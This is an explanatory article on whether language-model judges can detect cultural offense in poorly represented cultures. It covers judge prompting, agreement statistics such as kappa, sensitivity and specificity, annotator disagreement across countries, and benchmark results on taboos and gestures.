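# Can a language model judge cultural offense in cultures it represents poorly?

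## Model judges, cultural offense and the measures of agreement

When developers test a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they often use another language model to grade its thousands of answers. The grader is called the model judge, and the model it grades is the tested model. Judges are cheap and fast, and on ordinary English questions a good one agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. It is harder to establish whether a judge can also tell when an answer would offend people, especially those whose language or culture barely appears in the text the judge learned from.

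Suppose a user in France asks a chatbot what to give a neighbor as a thank-you, and the chatbot recommends chrysanthemums. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle local norms in ten countries, gives this as an example of an answer that is harmless in general but wrong in France, where the flower signifies death. The French put chrysanthemums on graves at Toussaint, the festival of 1 November. The Connexion's *Why chrysanthemums are the French 'flower of the dead'* traces the custom to 1919, when the government ordered flowers for every grave in the country to mark the armistice, and chrysanthemums were among the few still in bloom.

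The wording of the chatbot's answer doesn't reveal the problem, so a judge has to understand the language of the exchange and know what chrysanthemums mean in France. It also has to recognize that this meaning applies here, since the same bouquet would suit a cemetery, and in Japan the chrysanthemum is the emblem of the imperial house. Finally, it has to treat the mistake as worth flagging even though the answer is otherwise polite and useful.

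France is an easy case, though. The Connexion is an English-language newspaper for foreigners in France, so a model trained on web text has probably seen descriptions of the custom many times. A culture is poorly represented when the training data contain little about it, or mostly outsiders' descriptions. A model judging offense in such a culture may have nothing similar to draw on.

### How a model judge works

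Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the method its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters of chatbot answers in English, and it matched the human preference over 80% of the time.

A judge is a language model with a carefully written prompt. The developer writes a template with an instruction, a rubric (the criteria and what each score means) and empty slots for the item, which is normally a user's question plus the tested model's answer. A program fills the slots and sends the text to the judge, which generates a continuation that ends in a verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) writes this as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where the evaluation E is whatever the model P generates from the item x joined to the context C. A verdict can therefore draw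 only on what the judge absorbed in training and what the prompt contains. If neither includes the meaning of chrysanthemums, a rubric about "respect for local customs" won't supply it.

Verdicts come in two main forms. In single scoring, the judge gives one answer a number or a label, such as "offensive" or "not offensive". In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that single scores may miss subtle differences and may shift when the developer changes the judge model. With pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tested models, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. A comparison can also produce a winner when both answers are offensive, for example when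 both recommend chrysanthemums. A yes-or-no label for each answer avoids this problem and lets developers count how often a model offends.

Either form can include an answer key, which in mathematics is a worked solution. GPT-4 judged ten math questions twice each, with the candidate answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a key and in 3 of 20 with one. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately but was misled by the wrong answer it was shown, so a judge can fail to apply knowledge it has.

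For cultural offense, the answer key is a note that states which local norm is at stake, for instance that the French associate chrysanthemums with graves. Given the note, the judge only has to compare the answer with the norm, which it would otherwise have to supply itself. The judge prompt in XL-SafetyBench gives a hint but doesn't state the norm. Each item hides one culturally wrong detail in a larger request, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, where people consider that disrespectful. The judge receives the country, the full request, the tested model's answer and a short version of the request in which the mistake is easier to see. It must name the sensitivity itself and decide whether the answer recognized it. A good result with this hint is only weak evidence of what the same judge would catch without one.

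### Cultural offense and universal harm

A cultural offense is a breach of a group's norms, taboos or dignity as its members perceive it, though they do not always perceive it alike. A word-for-word translation of the chrysanthemum answer can lose the offense. By contrast, a violent threat translated into Hausa is still a threat, and a judge can recognize it without knowing anything about northern Nigeria.

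The right response also differs. A model should refuse to help with a threat, but it should help the user who wants to thank a neighbor and include a warning about the flowers. Choi and colleagues score the two abilities separately. Of the ten leading models they tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro had the best average on cultural sensitivity, recognizing 76.1% of the buried problems, yet it complied with 43.4% of prompts designed to extract harmful content. A judge's performance on threats and weapons is therefore a poor guide to its performance on taboos.

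The line between general harm and cultural offense is not sharp. An ethnic slur is harmful anywhere, but perhaps only locals know the word. The benchmark's cultural categories range from gifts, food and mourning to forms of address. They also include "legal landmines", such as blasphemy laws and laws against insulting a monarch, where a careless sentence can have worse consequences than social awkwardness.

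### Scarce language and scarce knowledge

People in the field often use "low-resource" for two problems without distinguishing them. The first is a shortage of language data. A low-resource language has little text and few labeled datasets for training and testing models, and a judge that handles it badly may misread a sentence or miss its tone. The second is a shortage of cultural knowledge. A judge may correctly interpret a sentence about a gift of flowers but lack the information that those flowers belong on a grave.

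In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) used 100 questions about population and health statistics to separate the effect of the country asked about from the effect of the language used. They asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and in four Nigerian languages. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for English and for Yorùbá, the language in which the models did worst.

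| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20 |
| Yorùbá | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

The top row shows a lack of knowledge rather than a language problem, since models handle English best and still lose about 30 points when the subject is Nigeria. The American and British columns show the reverse, because the models can state the facts in English but often cannot in Yorùbá. Letting the models answer a Yorùbá question about Nigeria in English recovered only 1.9 points, so difficulty writing Yorùbá does not explain their low scores.

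Official statistics are very different from taboos, and the proportions may well differ for norms. When Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries, in English, their best model answered 96% of the culture questions correctly but only 26% of the statistics questions. Everyday customs are closer to offense, and there too a model's weak knowledge of a culture and its weakness in the language can occur separately. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) collected questions about food, family, holidays and similar topics, with answers from native speakers. Asked in Arabic, GPT-4.1 matched the local answers on 64.6% of questions about Egypt and 31.2% of those about Morocco. Part of that gap is probably an artifact, because the scoring required an exact match after some tidying of word forms and could reject a correct Moroccan answer that was worded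 differently. But the model also did better on Egypt in English, by 58.2% to 43.4%. On questions about Ireland, the obstacle was the language, as it scored 60% in English and 41% in Irish.

Fluency in a language, then, does not guarantee knowledge of its culture. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models specialized for particular countries, and most of them recognized fewer than 15% of the buried sensitivities. A French, a German and a Turkish model recognized none. Many of these models are small, which must explain some of the failure, but several large ones also did poorly. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) found that older general models performed better in Western languages but did not consistently know more about Western countries.

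There is a complication, which is that a weak command of a language can hide knowledge that a model does have. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, studied about 80 models in 13 languages. They first measured how much ability a model loses when questions with no cultural content move from English into the local language. Then they measured the same change on questions about the local culture, and subtracted:

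knowledge gap = change on cultural questions − change on general questions

In Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest resources in the study, the log-odds of a right answer were lower than in English by an average of 1.22 on general questions and 0.27 on cultural ones. The odds therefore fell to roughly 30% of their English level on general questions but only to about 76% on cultural ones. The difference of 0.95 is the local language's advantage on cultural questions after allowing for the models' poorer grasp of the language, and such an advantage appeared in 98% of the combinations of model and language. On average, the models still did better in English than in Telugu or Nepali on both kinds of question. The method assumes that a question is equally hard in both languages, which is doubtful where a local term carries a hint that the translation drops. Still, a judge's failure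 on a Nepali text does not prove that the norm was missing from its training data.

### Measuring a judge against people

Researchers evaluate a model judge by comparing its verdicts with a human reference, the labels that people have given to the same answers. For cultural offense, those people should be native annotators, members of the language community or culture concerned. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings…* (Doğruöz and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, eight of which report no check against human or other trusted labels. Three of those eight used judges on low-resource languages.

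The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers that the judge and the human annotators label the same way. In an invented example, native annotators find 10 of 100 answers offensive. The judge flags 4 of those 10, and 2 others that the annotators consider fine. Agreement is 92%, even though the judge misses 6 of the 10 offensive answers.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
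|---|---|---|---|
| Natives: offensive | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Natives: inoffensive | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The judge and the natives agree on 92% of the answers (4 that both flag and 88 that neither flags). This is only two percentage points more than a judge that never flagged anything would score.

Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement p<sub>e</sub> that would arise if both raters handed out their labels at random, each at their usual rate:

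κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here the native raters flag 10% of answers and the judge flags 6%. By chance, both would flag 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006 of the answers and both would pass 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.852. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.852) / 0.148, or about 0.46, which is conventionally called moderate agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which is exactly what the judge that flags nothing gets.

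Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly offensive answers that the judge flags, here 4 of 10, or 40%. Specificity is the share of inoffensive answers that it does not flag, here 88 of 90, or about 98%. The judge therefore misses six of every ten offensive answers, even though it agrees with the natives on 92% of all answers. A developer relying on this judge would report that the tested model offends in 6% of its answers, when the natives found 10% offensive.

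How meaningful a given percentage of agreement is depends on how common the offenses are. Choi and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.2, with native annotators on 350 answers and found 87.6% agreement with a kappa of 0.75. Agreement is lower than in the invented example, but kappa is far higher because the agreement expected by chance is about 50%, calculated from the kappa formula, compared with 85% in the example.

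When nearly all labels are the same, a few cases can change kappa sharply. In another invented example, two raters each flag 2 answers in 100 and choose different ones. They agree on 96 answers, but kappa is about −0.02. That near-zero value isn't wrong, since the raters agreed on no offensive answer, but kappa would have been 0.49 if they had shared just one flag. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures for this reason.

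Researchers use Fleiss' kappa when there are three or more raters. It takes the share of rater pairs that agree on each answer, averages that over all answers, and corrects for chance using the frequency of each label across all raters. Kappa needs careful interpretation if the judge is one of the raters, because close agreement between two native raters can raise it even when the judge often disagrees with them.

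Researchers usually compare scores on a scale, such as offensiveness from 1 to 5, with a rank correlation, which measures how closely the judge's ordering of the answers matches people's. Spearman's version replaces the scores with ranks and correlates those. Kendall's version compares every pair of answers and, ignoring ties, subtracts the share that the judge and people order differently from the share they order the same way. Both range from −1 to 1, and neither changes if all of the judge's scores shift by the same amount. A judge that rates every answer one point milder than the natives do therefore has a perfect rank correlation, but if the developer uses its scores to remove answers rated 4 or more, every answer that the natives rated exactly 4 gets through.

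Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should choose judges by sensitivity and specificity together. They describe two judges tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first judge was right 90% of the time and missed 36 violations; the second was right 85% of the time and missed 20. Kappa, calculated from the paper's counts, is also higher for the first judge (0.42 against 0.38). Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is higher for the second (0.81 against 0.75). The second judge also raised 133 false alarms, compared with 69 for the first, so whether it is the better choice depends on what happens to flagged responses.

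Their main argument concerns comparisons between tested models. The difference a judge reports between two models is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is about 0.38 for the judge in the 100-answer example. If one model offends in 10% of its answers and another in 20%, that judge will report roughly 6% and 10%. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate with both models, which is false if it shares one model's errors. The reliability of the factor also depends on the human sample used to estimate it. If that sample contains only ten offensive answers, a sensitivity of 40% has a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 74%.

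## Whose judgment counts as the correct answer

Researchers who measure a judge's sensitivity, specificity and kappa against native annotators' labels treat those labels as correct and count every departure from them as the judge's error. Whether something is offensive depends on what people in the culture think, whereas the solution to a mathematics problem does not depend on who checks it. If the French stopped associating chrysanthemums with graves, a bouquet of them would no longer be a mistake. The reference labels therefore have to come from members of the culture. But members disagree with each other, so researchers who need one label per text have to decide whose objections count.

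For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) collected labels for the same 300 memes in five countries. One meme's caption was about arriving just in time for New Year in Cologne, and only the German panel called it hate speech. Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints from New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offenses, and a national controversy over refugee policy followed. The caption looks harmless to an outsider who doesn't know this.

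### How far countries differ

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of this kind, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight cultural regions, and each person rated 40 English social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19, on a scale that starts at 0) and in Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and in the East and Southeast Asian group (0.80 each). Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Giving half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language narrowed the gaps between regions but did not close them.

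However, country explained only 2.9% of the variation in ratings and region another 0.7%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. Moral outlook accounted for part of these individual differences. People who scored above their country's average on concern about harm to others gave higher ratings, but the country's average had no significant effect. So although average ratings differ by nationality, nationality is a poor guide to what a particular person will find offensive.

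Two smaller studies tested whether disagreement between countries is more than ordinary disagreement between people. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, collected labels for 1,580 English posts in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Bui and colleagues translated their memes and used panels in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Both teams took the majority label of at least five people per country. They also drew random panels of five from all the countries combined and measured how often two of these panels agreed.

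| | Two random panels | Average pair of countries | Least similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 81% | 78.8% | 74% (Singapore and South Africa) |
| Bui and colleagues | 79% | 74% | 67% (US and India) |

Nationality reduced agreement by about 2 points on average in the first study, and by 7 points for the least similar pairs. In the second study, it reduced agreement by about 5 points on average and 12 for the least similar pairs. These differences are too large to be due to chance. But two mixed panels disagree on about a fifth of the items, so much of the disagreement would remain even if nationality made no difference.

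Agreement between countries also varies by subject. In the meme study, it averaged 78% on religion but 61% on LGBTQ+ topics, where the American and Chinese panels agreed on only 42% of memes. Bui and colleagues also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the Indian and American panels had disagreed. About 85% of the explanations concerned culture, such as social norms, political history or a stereotype that exists in only one of the countries. Language errors accounted for 5%.

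All of these texts are social media posts or memes, and the researchers often picked them because they were contentious. People probably agree more about an established custom such as funeral flowers, so the figures may not apply directly to everyday chatbot answers.

### Insiders and outsiders

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that outside annotators do not err in a predictable direction that a researcher could correct for. The team collected labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups in the United States, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and Asian people. Three members of the group and three non-members labeled each post. All of them judged whether the post would be toxic to the group it was about, so the outsiders were estimating the insiders' reaction rather than reporting their own.

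Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Usually the outsiders saw harm where the insiders saw none, which the researchers call amplified harm. This was common for posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders recognized. Some of the 27.5% is ordinary disagreement, since annotators agreed only modestly on posts about any one group (0.30 to 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure interpreted much like kappa). But because the direction of disagreement varied by group, no single correction would turn outsiders' labels into insiders' labels.

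Outsiders probably miss some harm because they don't know a word. In the study by Lee and colleagues, majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa labeled a post containing a slur for Aboriginal Australians as hate, but majorities in Singapore and the United States did not. For images, the 2024 study *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* found that people outside a region were more likely than those inside it to accept stereotyped pictures as representative of it. An outsider may therefore approve a caricature that locals would resent.

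Nationality alone does not make someone an insider. In *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of content moderation in the Global South, an industry practitioner recalled that their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand. In a spreadsheet, those labels would have looked like the judgments of local speakers.

### Disagreement inside a group

Members of a community can disagree about slurs against their own group. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed and use among themselves. They asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities to label posts containing a slur against their own group. Agreement was little better than chance, with alpha between 0.06 and 0.21. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, the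 participants had no training for the task, and the posts often didn't show who was speaking to whom. Even so, a study would normally recruit these people as the authority on such words.

Researchers have studied which demographic traits predict disagreement within a country, with mixed results. In *IndoToxic2024*, Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2024) collected labels for Indonesian posts from 19 annotators, most of them nominated by vulnerable communities. On one text, all the Christians saw hate speech and none of the non-Christians did. Men labeled 19.3% of their texts as toxic and women 13%, while place of residence made no detectable difference. The study had only six men, so one or two strict annotators could have produced the gender gap. Agreement between men and women (0.58) was also no lower than agreement among men (0.54), and some texts about women divided the annotators by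 education instead of gender.

Age and gender are weak predictors elsewhere too. *Who and What?* (2026) analyzed a dataset of offensiveness ratings and found that no annotator trait predicted the ratings by itself. Age mattered only in combination with the number of hateful words in a text, and gender only in combination with the number of proper names. Age and gender can also affect whose answers are kept. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data from the 21 countries and found that women and people over 50 were slightly more likely to say that they did not understand a comment. The researchers removed those answers before the main analysis, as is common practice.

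Diaspora members pose a harder problem. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had native speakers label YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for sexism. In a first pilot, a few participants' labels differed sharply from the rest. These participants included a person of another nationality and a national who was born and lived outside the region. The researchers then required annotators to be citizens who were born and lived in the country. Bui and colleagues went further and selected people who considered themselves monocultural. Such rules make the reference labels more consistent, but the labels then represent only residents. A Moroccan family in Brussels may use the same chatbot and have different sensitivities, and a few pilot participants provide little evidence of how much those sensitivities differ.

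Some disagreement between annotators is error. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examined the 50 chatbot answers on which its Arabic annotators disagreed most about cultural appropriateness. The most common subjects included politics, sect, religion and family. An answer about a daughter living with her boyfriend was rated 1, 1 and 5 because an annotator made a mistake. An answer about buying beer under the legal age received the same ratings because the annotators applied different standards.

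Studies can test whether annotators disagree out of carelessness or conviction by including repeated items and items with clear answers. Bazaid and Zubiaga's nine annotators labeled at least 95% of the clear cases correctly and repeated their earlier label on 93.4% of the repeated comments. Yet agreement (kappa) among the three annotators who shared a dialect averaged only about 0.53, and they split on 34.1% of comments. The three Moroccans labeled between 33% and 55% of the same comments sexist. Since each was self-consistent, they probably had different standards for what counts as sexist.

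### Turning five labels into one

Suppose five native annotators read a chatbot's answer. Three find it inoffensive, one calls it offensive and one calls it hateful, meaning that it attacks a particular group.

A majority vote of three to two labels the item inoffensive. If a model judge flags it as offensive, that counts as a false alarm and lowers the judge's specificity.

*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), a study of offensive hand gestures, uses a threshold that protects minorities. It counts an item as offensive if at least three of five annotators object to any degree, or if at least one calls it hateful. The example meets only the second condition, which is enough to make the answer offensive. The same judge has now correctly detected an offense, which a judge that passes the answer would miss.

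The third option is to keep the whole distribution, here 60% inoffensive, 20% offensive and 20% hateful. The judge then estimates the share of people who object, and its error is the distance between its estimate and 40%. Bazaid and Zubiaga double this distance, which gives 0 for a perfect estimate and 2 for the worst possible one.

| Judge's output | Majority vote | Minority threshold | Distance from the distribution |
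|---|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" | wrong | right | 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2 |
| "Not offensive" | right | wrong | 2 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.8 |
| "40% would object" | right, if rounded to "no" | wrong, if rounded to "no" | 0 |

The threshold can catch offense to a minority that majority vote would miss. If a fifth of the population belongs to a religious community that finds a certain phrase hateful, and nobody else minds it, the chance that at least three of five randomly chosen annotators belong to the community is about 6%. Majority vote will therefore almost always label the phrase harmless. The chance that at least one annotator belongs to the community is 67%, and one is enough to meet the threshold.

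Because the threshold is so sensitive, it will mislabel about 14% of innocent items if each annotator mistakenly calls such an item hateful 3% of the time. The result can also depend on one person's choice of word. If the fifth annotator in the example had written "offensive" instead of "hateful", the answer would have counted as inoffensive under the threshold too. People are often unsure which of these two words applies. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied a hate speech dataset in which annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, everyone objected, but some chose "hate speech" and others "offensive".

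Keeping the distribution of ratings avoids a cutoff and preserves information that an average would lose. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a comment that dismisses women's studies as dumb. Eight people rated its offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5: four gave it a 5, three a 1 and one a 3. The mean of 3.25 suggests mild offense, but only one of the eight gave a rating near it. With only five annotators, however, the distribution is very rough. If two of the five object, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that would object runs from about 5% to 85%.

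Training on the distribution of annotators' labels also does not solve the problem. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained small Arabic models on the share of annotators who saw sexism in a comment, the models matched the annotators better on disputed comments but worse on unanimous ones. Models trained to predict each annotator separately did not reliably identify the disputed comments either.

For a test of cultural offense, a threshold seems the better default when missing an insult would do serious harm and the annotators are well trained, while majority vote seems better when false alarms would do more damage. Researchers should publish each annotator's labels so that others can apply a different rule.

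### Reading a judge's score

Human disagreement also limits how high a judge can score. The Arabic comments allow a simple calculation. All three annotators agreed on 65.9% of comments and split two to one on 34.1%. On a split comment, only one of the three possible pairs of annotators agrees, so two annotators picked at random agree on

0.659 + 0.341 × 1/3 ≈ 77% of comments.

Now take an ideal judge that always gives the majority label. On a split comment it matches two of the three annotators, so its average agreement with a single annotator is

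0.659 + 0.341 × 2/3 ≈ 89%.

A judge that agrees with individual annotators 77% of the time is therefore doing as well as another native speaker would, and no judge that gives one label per comment could exceed 89%. Comparing the 77% with 100% would badly underrate the judge. The 89% limit does not apply when the reference is the majority label, which a judge could in principle match every time. But three different native speakers would produce somewhat different majority labels, so the last few points below 100% mean little.

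The limits are far tighter on the most disputed material. In the reanalysis by Davani and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement between people from the same region was only 0.09 to 0.14, close to the 0.10 to 0.11 between people from different regions. The researchers had chosen half of the comments because people were likely to disagree about them. A low score against any one of those annotators would be almost no evidence of how well a model judges offense.

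Disagreement among annotators does not explain every gap in a model's scores, however. Lee and colleagues tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on posts where all five annotators from a country agreed. It matched 95% of the unanimous American labels and 87% of the unanimous Singaporean ones. This gap must come from the model or from differences in which posts each country was unanimous on. A judge's score is therefore worth reporting separately for unanimous and disputed items, because errors on unanimous items are much harder to attribute to the reference labels.

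### The objection that there is no correct answer

A skeptic could argue that testing a model's judgment of offense is misguided. If individuals differ far more than countries, and even the targets of a slur disagree about it, there may be no fact about what is offensive for a judge to get right or wrong. A test would then measure only whether the judge shares the labelers' tastes. Researchers in the field accept part of this argument. Davani and colleagues explicitly decline to treat any cultural group's labels as more correct than another's.

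The solution is to ask the model what share of adults in Morocco, for example, would find an answer offensive. That question has a correct answer, which a survey can estimate, even if "Is this answer offensive?" has no single answer. If the model predicts 5% and the survey finds 60%, the model is wrong, whatever one thinks about the nature of offense. An election forecast can likewise be wrong even though no party is the correct one to vote for.

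Researchers already ask models to predict other people's judgments. Bazaid and Zubiaga told models that three Arabic speakers had judged a comment and asked how many had called it sexist. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), the model receives a description of an annotator and is asked how that person would rate a post. Human annotators can answer such questions too. Yerukola and colleagues asked theirs whether a gesture could offend others in the region, not whether it offended them personally.

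A model can clearly fail this kind of test, so the question is not trivial. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether posts were hateful, its answers matched the American majority 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean majority 74.7%. When they asked whether the posts were hateful in Singapore, agreement with the Singaporean majority was 73.3%, so naming the country did not improve the model's predictions of Singaporeans' judgments. Newer models may well do better.

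The reply depends on how well the group is defined and sampled. *GENDIS* (2026), which collected labels for YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, acknowledges that its small local panels cannot fully represent their countries. In the Arabic study, the "Moroccans" are two men and one woman, all between 20 and 31. A judge that matches them has predicted the judgments of three young people, and calling the result Moroccan opinion is an extrapolation. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues consulted community organizations about the standards before testing chatbots in 11 languages used in India. Such consultation helps ensure that the questions matter locally, but it does not make a small panel representative.

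An accurate prediction of offense also doesn't settle what a chatbot should do. A judge might correctly predict that most people in a country would take offense at a respectful sentence about a despised minority, but that doesn't establish that the chatbot should avoid the sentence. Davani and colleagues warn that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with fairness to marginalized people within it.

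## What models know about local taboos and insults

A judge without an answer key has to know something about Morocco to predict whether Moroccans would object to an answer. It may miss an offense because it doesn't know the norm or doesn't recall it, which lowers its sensitivity. It may also raise a false alarm, for instance by treating a gesture that is insulting in one country as insulting everywhere, which lowers its specificity. A test has to measure both, because a judge that flags every answer misses no offenses but also flags all the harmless answers.

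### Gestures and false alarms

MC-SIGNS, a dataset that Yerukola and colleagues published in February 2025, contains 288 pairs of gesture and country, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. All five annotators who rated the OK sign for Türkiye called it hateful, because it is used there as a homophobic insult, while all five who rated it for Argentina found it harmless.

The researchers took 181 of the gesture-country pairs from travel advice, etiquette guides and anthropological studies that describe the gesture as offensive. Such sources seldom mention where a gesture is harmless, so the researchers also paired every gesture with the United States and Canada, and asked two language models to suggest countries where gestures that offend Americans might be acceptable. Many of the suggestions were wrong, but this had little effect because people then rated every pair.

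Yerukola and colleagues asked 268 annotators to label gestures as hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive, or to say they were unsure. Each pair of gesture and country received an average of 4.89 labels. The team recruited annotators by United Nations subregion, so people from elsewhere in Southeast Asia could rate a gesture for Vietnam. Two annotators agreed 76% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance (alpha) was 0.39. The team counted a gesture as offensive if even one annotator labeled it hateful, so the OK sign counts as offensive in the United States too, where one of five annotators connected it with white supremacists.

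The researchers then gave nine language models the name and description of each gesture, named the country and asked for one of the four labels. The models flagged 63% to 99% of the offensive gestures (sensitivity) but correctly cleared only 1% to 61% of the harmless ones (specificity). The smallest model, Gemma-2B, flagged 99% of both. A model that picked labels at random would flag 75% of both, since three of the four labels count as offensive. Verdicts that flag harmless gestures as often as offensive ones carry no information about which gestures are offensive.

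GPT-4o, which saw a photograph of each gesture instead of a description, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 42%. Suppose a judge with these rates grades 1,000 answers, of which 100 are offensive. It would flag 87 of the offensive answers and 522 of the 900 harmless ones. A developer relying on it would conclude that 61% of the answers offend people, but only one flag in seven would be correct.

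The labeling rule does not explain the false alarms, because it favors the offensive label. A gesture counts as harmless only if no annotator called it hateful and at most two objected to it. The results were similar when the team required all five annotators to object before a gesture counted as offensive. Describing the setting barely changed the language models' judgments, and it made the over-flagging worse in models given photographs.

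The models also did better on the United States than on other countries. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision classified 65% of the American cases correctly and 48.3% of the others. The comparison covers only about two dozen gestures, so a few of them could shift the figures by several points.

In a further experiment, the researchers described a purpose instead of naming a gesture. Americans cross their fingers to wish someone luck, but in Vietnam the gesture can be deeply offensive, particularly to women, so a model asked how to wish someone luck there should not suggest it. Across ten gestures with a harmless American meaning, GPT-4 recommended the offensive gesture in 36.2% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 69%. Yet Llama-3.1-8B had shown the best balance of sensitivity and specificity when it classified gestures by name. Evidently, a model can label a named gesture correctly and still recommend it when the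 prompt describes only a purpose.

### Newer models and a larger set of taboos

The models in the gesture study date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of both failures, with 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract candidate taboos from websites. They kept a taboo if it appeared in an authoritative source, such as a government publication, or in at least two weaker ones, and three experts checked each taboo.

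One of the taboos is giving a green hat to a Chinese man, since it implies that his wife is unfaithful. The researchers asked models directly whether this is acceptable. To detect over-sensitivity, they asked the same question about a Saudi man, for whom a green hat has good associations. They also wrote trap questions, which hide the taboo in an innocent-looking request. A model falls into the trap if its answer ignores the taboo or endorses breaking it. The table gives results in English for five of the twelve model versions they tested.

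| Model | Direct questions about taboos answered correctly | Harmless acts accepted | Traps the model fell into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 70.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-14B (with reasoning) | 76.3% | 86.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.1% | 80.3% | 71.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 76.6% | 79.3% | 81.8% |
| PolyLM-13B | 45.3% | 58.3% | 92.2% |

The first two columns are roughly a model's sensitivity and specificity when it judges a single named act. Apart from PolyLM, which is close to guessing, these models are far better balanced than those in the gesture study. They still miss at least about a quarter of the taboos and wrongly flag between a tenth and a fifth of harmless acts. The questions are also easier than the gesture questions because they have two possible answers instead of four.

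The trap results are much worse, and ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause. He and colleagues sorted the taboos by whether a model recognized them when asked directly and whether it then behaved safely. GPT-4o-mini recognized 95% of them in English but fell into the trap on 71% of those it recognized. Their standard for recognition must be lenient, since the same model answered only 76% of the individual questions correctly, but most of its failures still involved taboos it knew something about.

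Training can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, only on trap questions with good answers cut the share of traps it fell into from 67.5% to 22%. But its accuracy on direct questions also fell, from 75.6% to 69%, because it began to react to sensitive words regardless of the culture. Adding training examples based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, reduced this side effect.

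### Taboos buried in ordinary requests

The strongest evidence on recent models comes from the cultural half of XL-SafetyBench, where Choi and colleagues measured how often a model notices a taboo that no one has pointed out. For each of ten countries, a model with web search proposed local sensitivities, from old customs to recent controversies. It was told to leave out norms common to several countries, customs that locals now ignore, and anything on the first page of a generic travel guide. Two native speakers per country, who had each lived there for at least 15 years, rejected or ranked the candidates until 20 remained. Another model wrote scenarios around each sensitivity, and the native speakers chose five per sensitivity, for a total of 100 scenarios per country.

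Each scenario is a casual request of four to six sentences. Someone planning a Christmas party in Seoul might ask for a shopping list and add that they'll write the guests' names in red ink, which is taboo in South Korea. The model passes if it explicitly recognizes the problem. The calculation leaves out answers that don't engage with the scenario.

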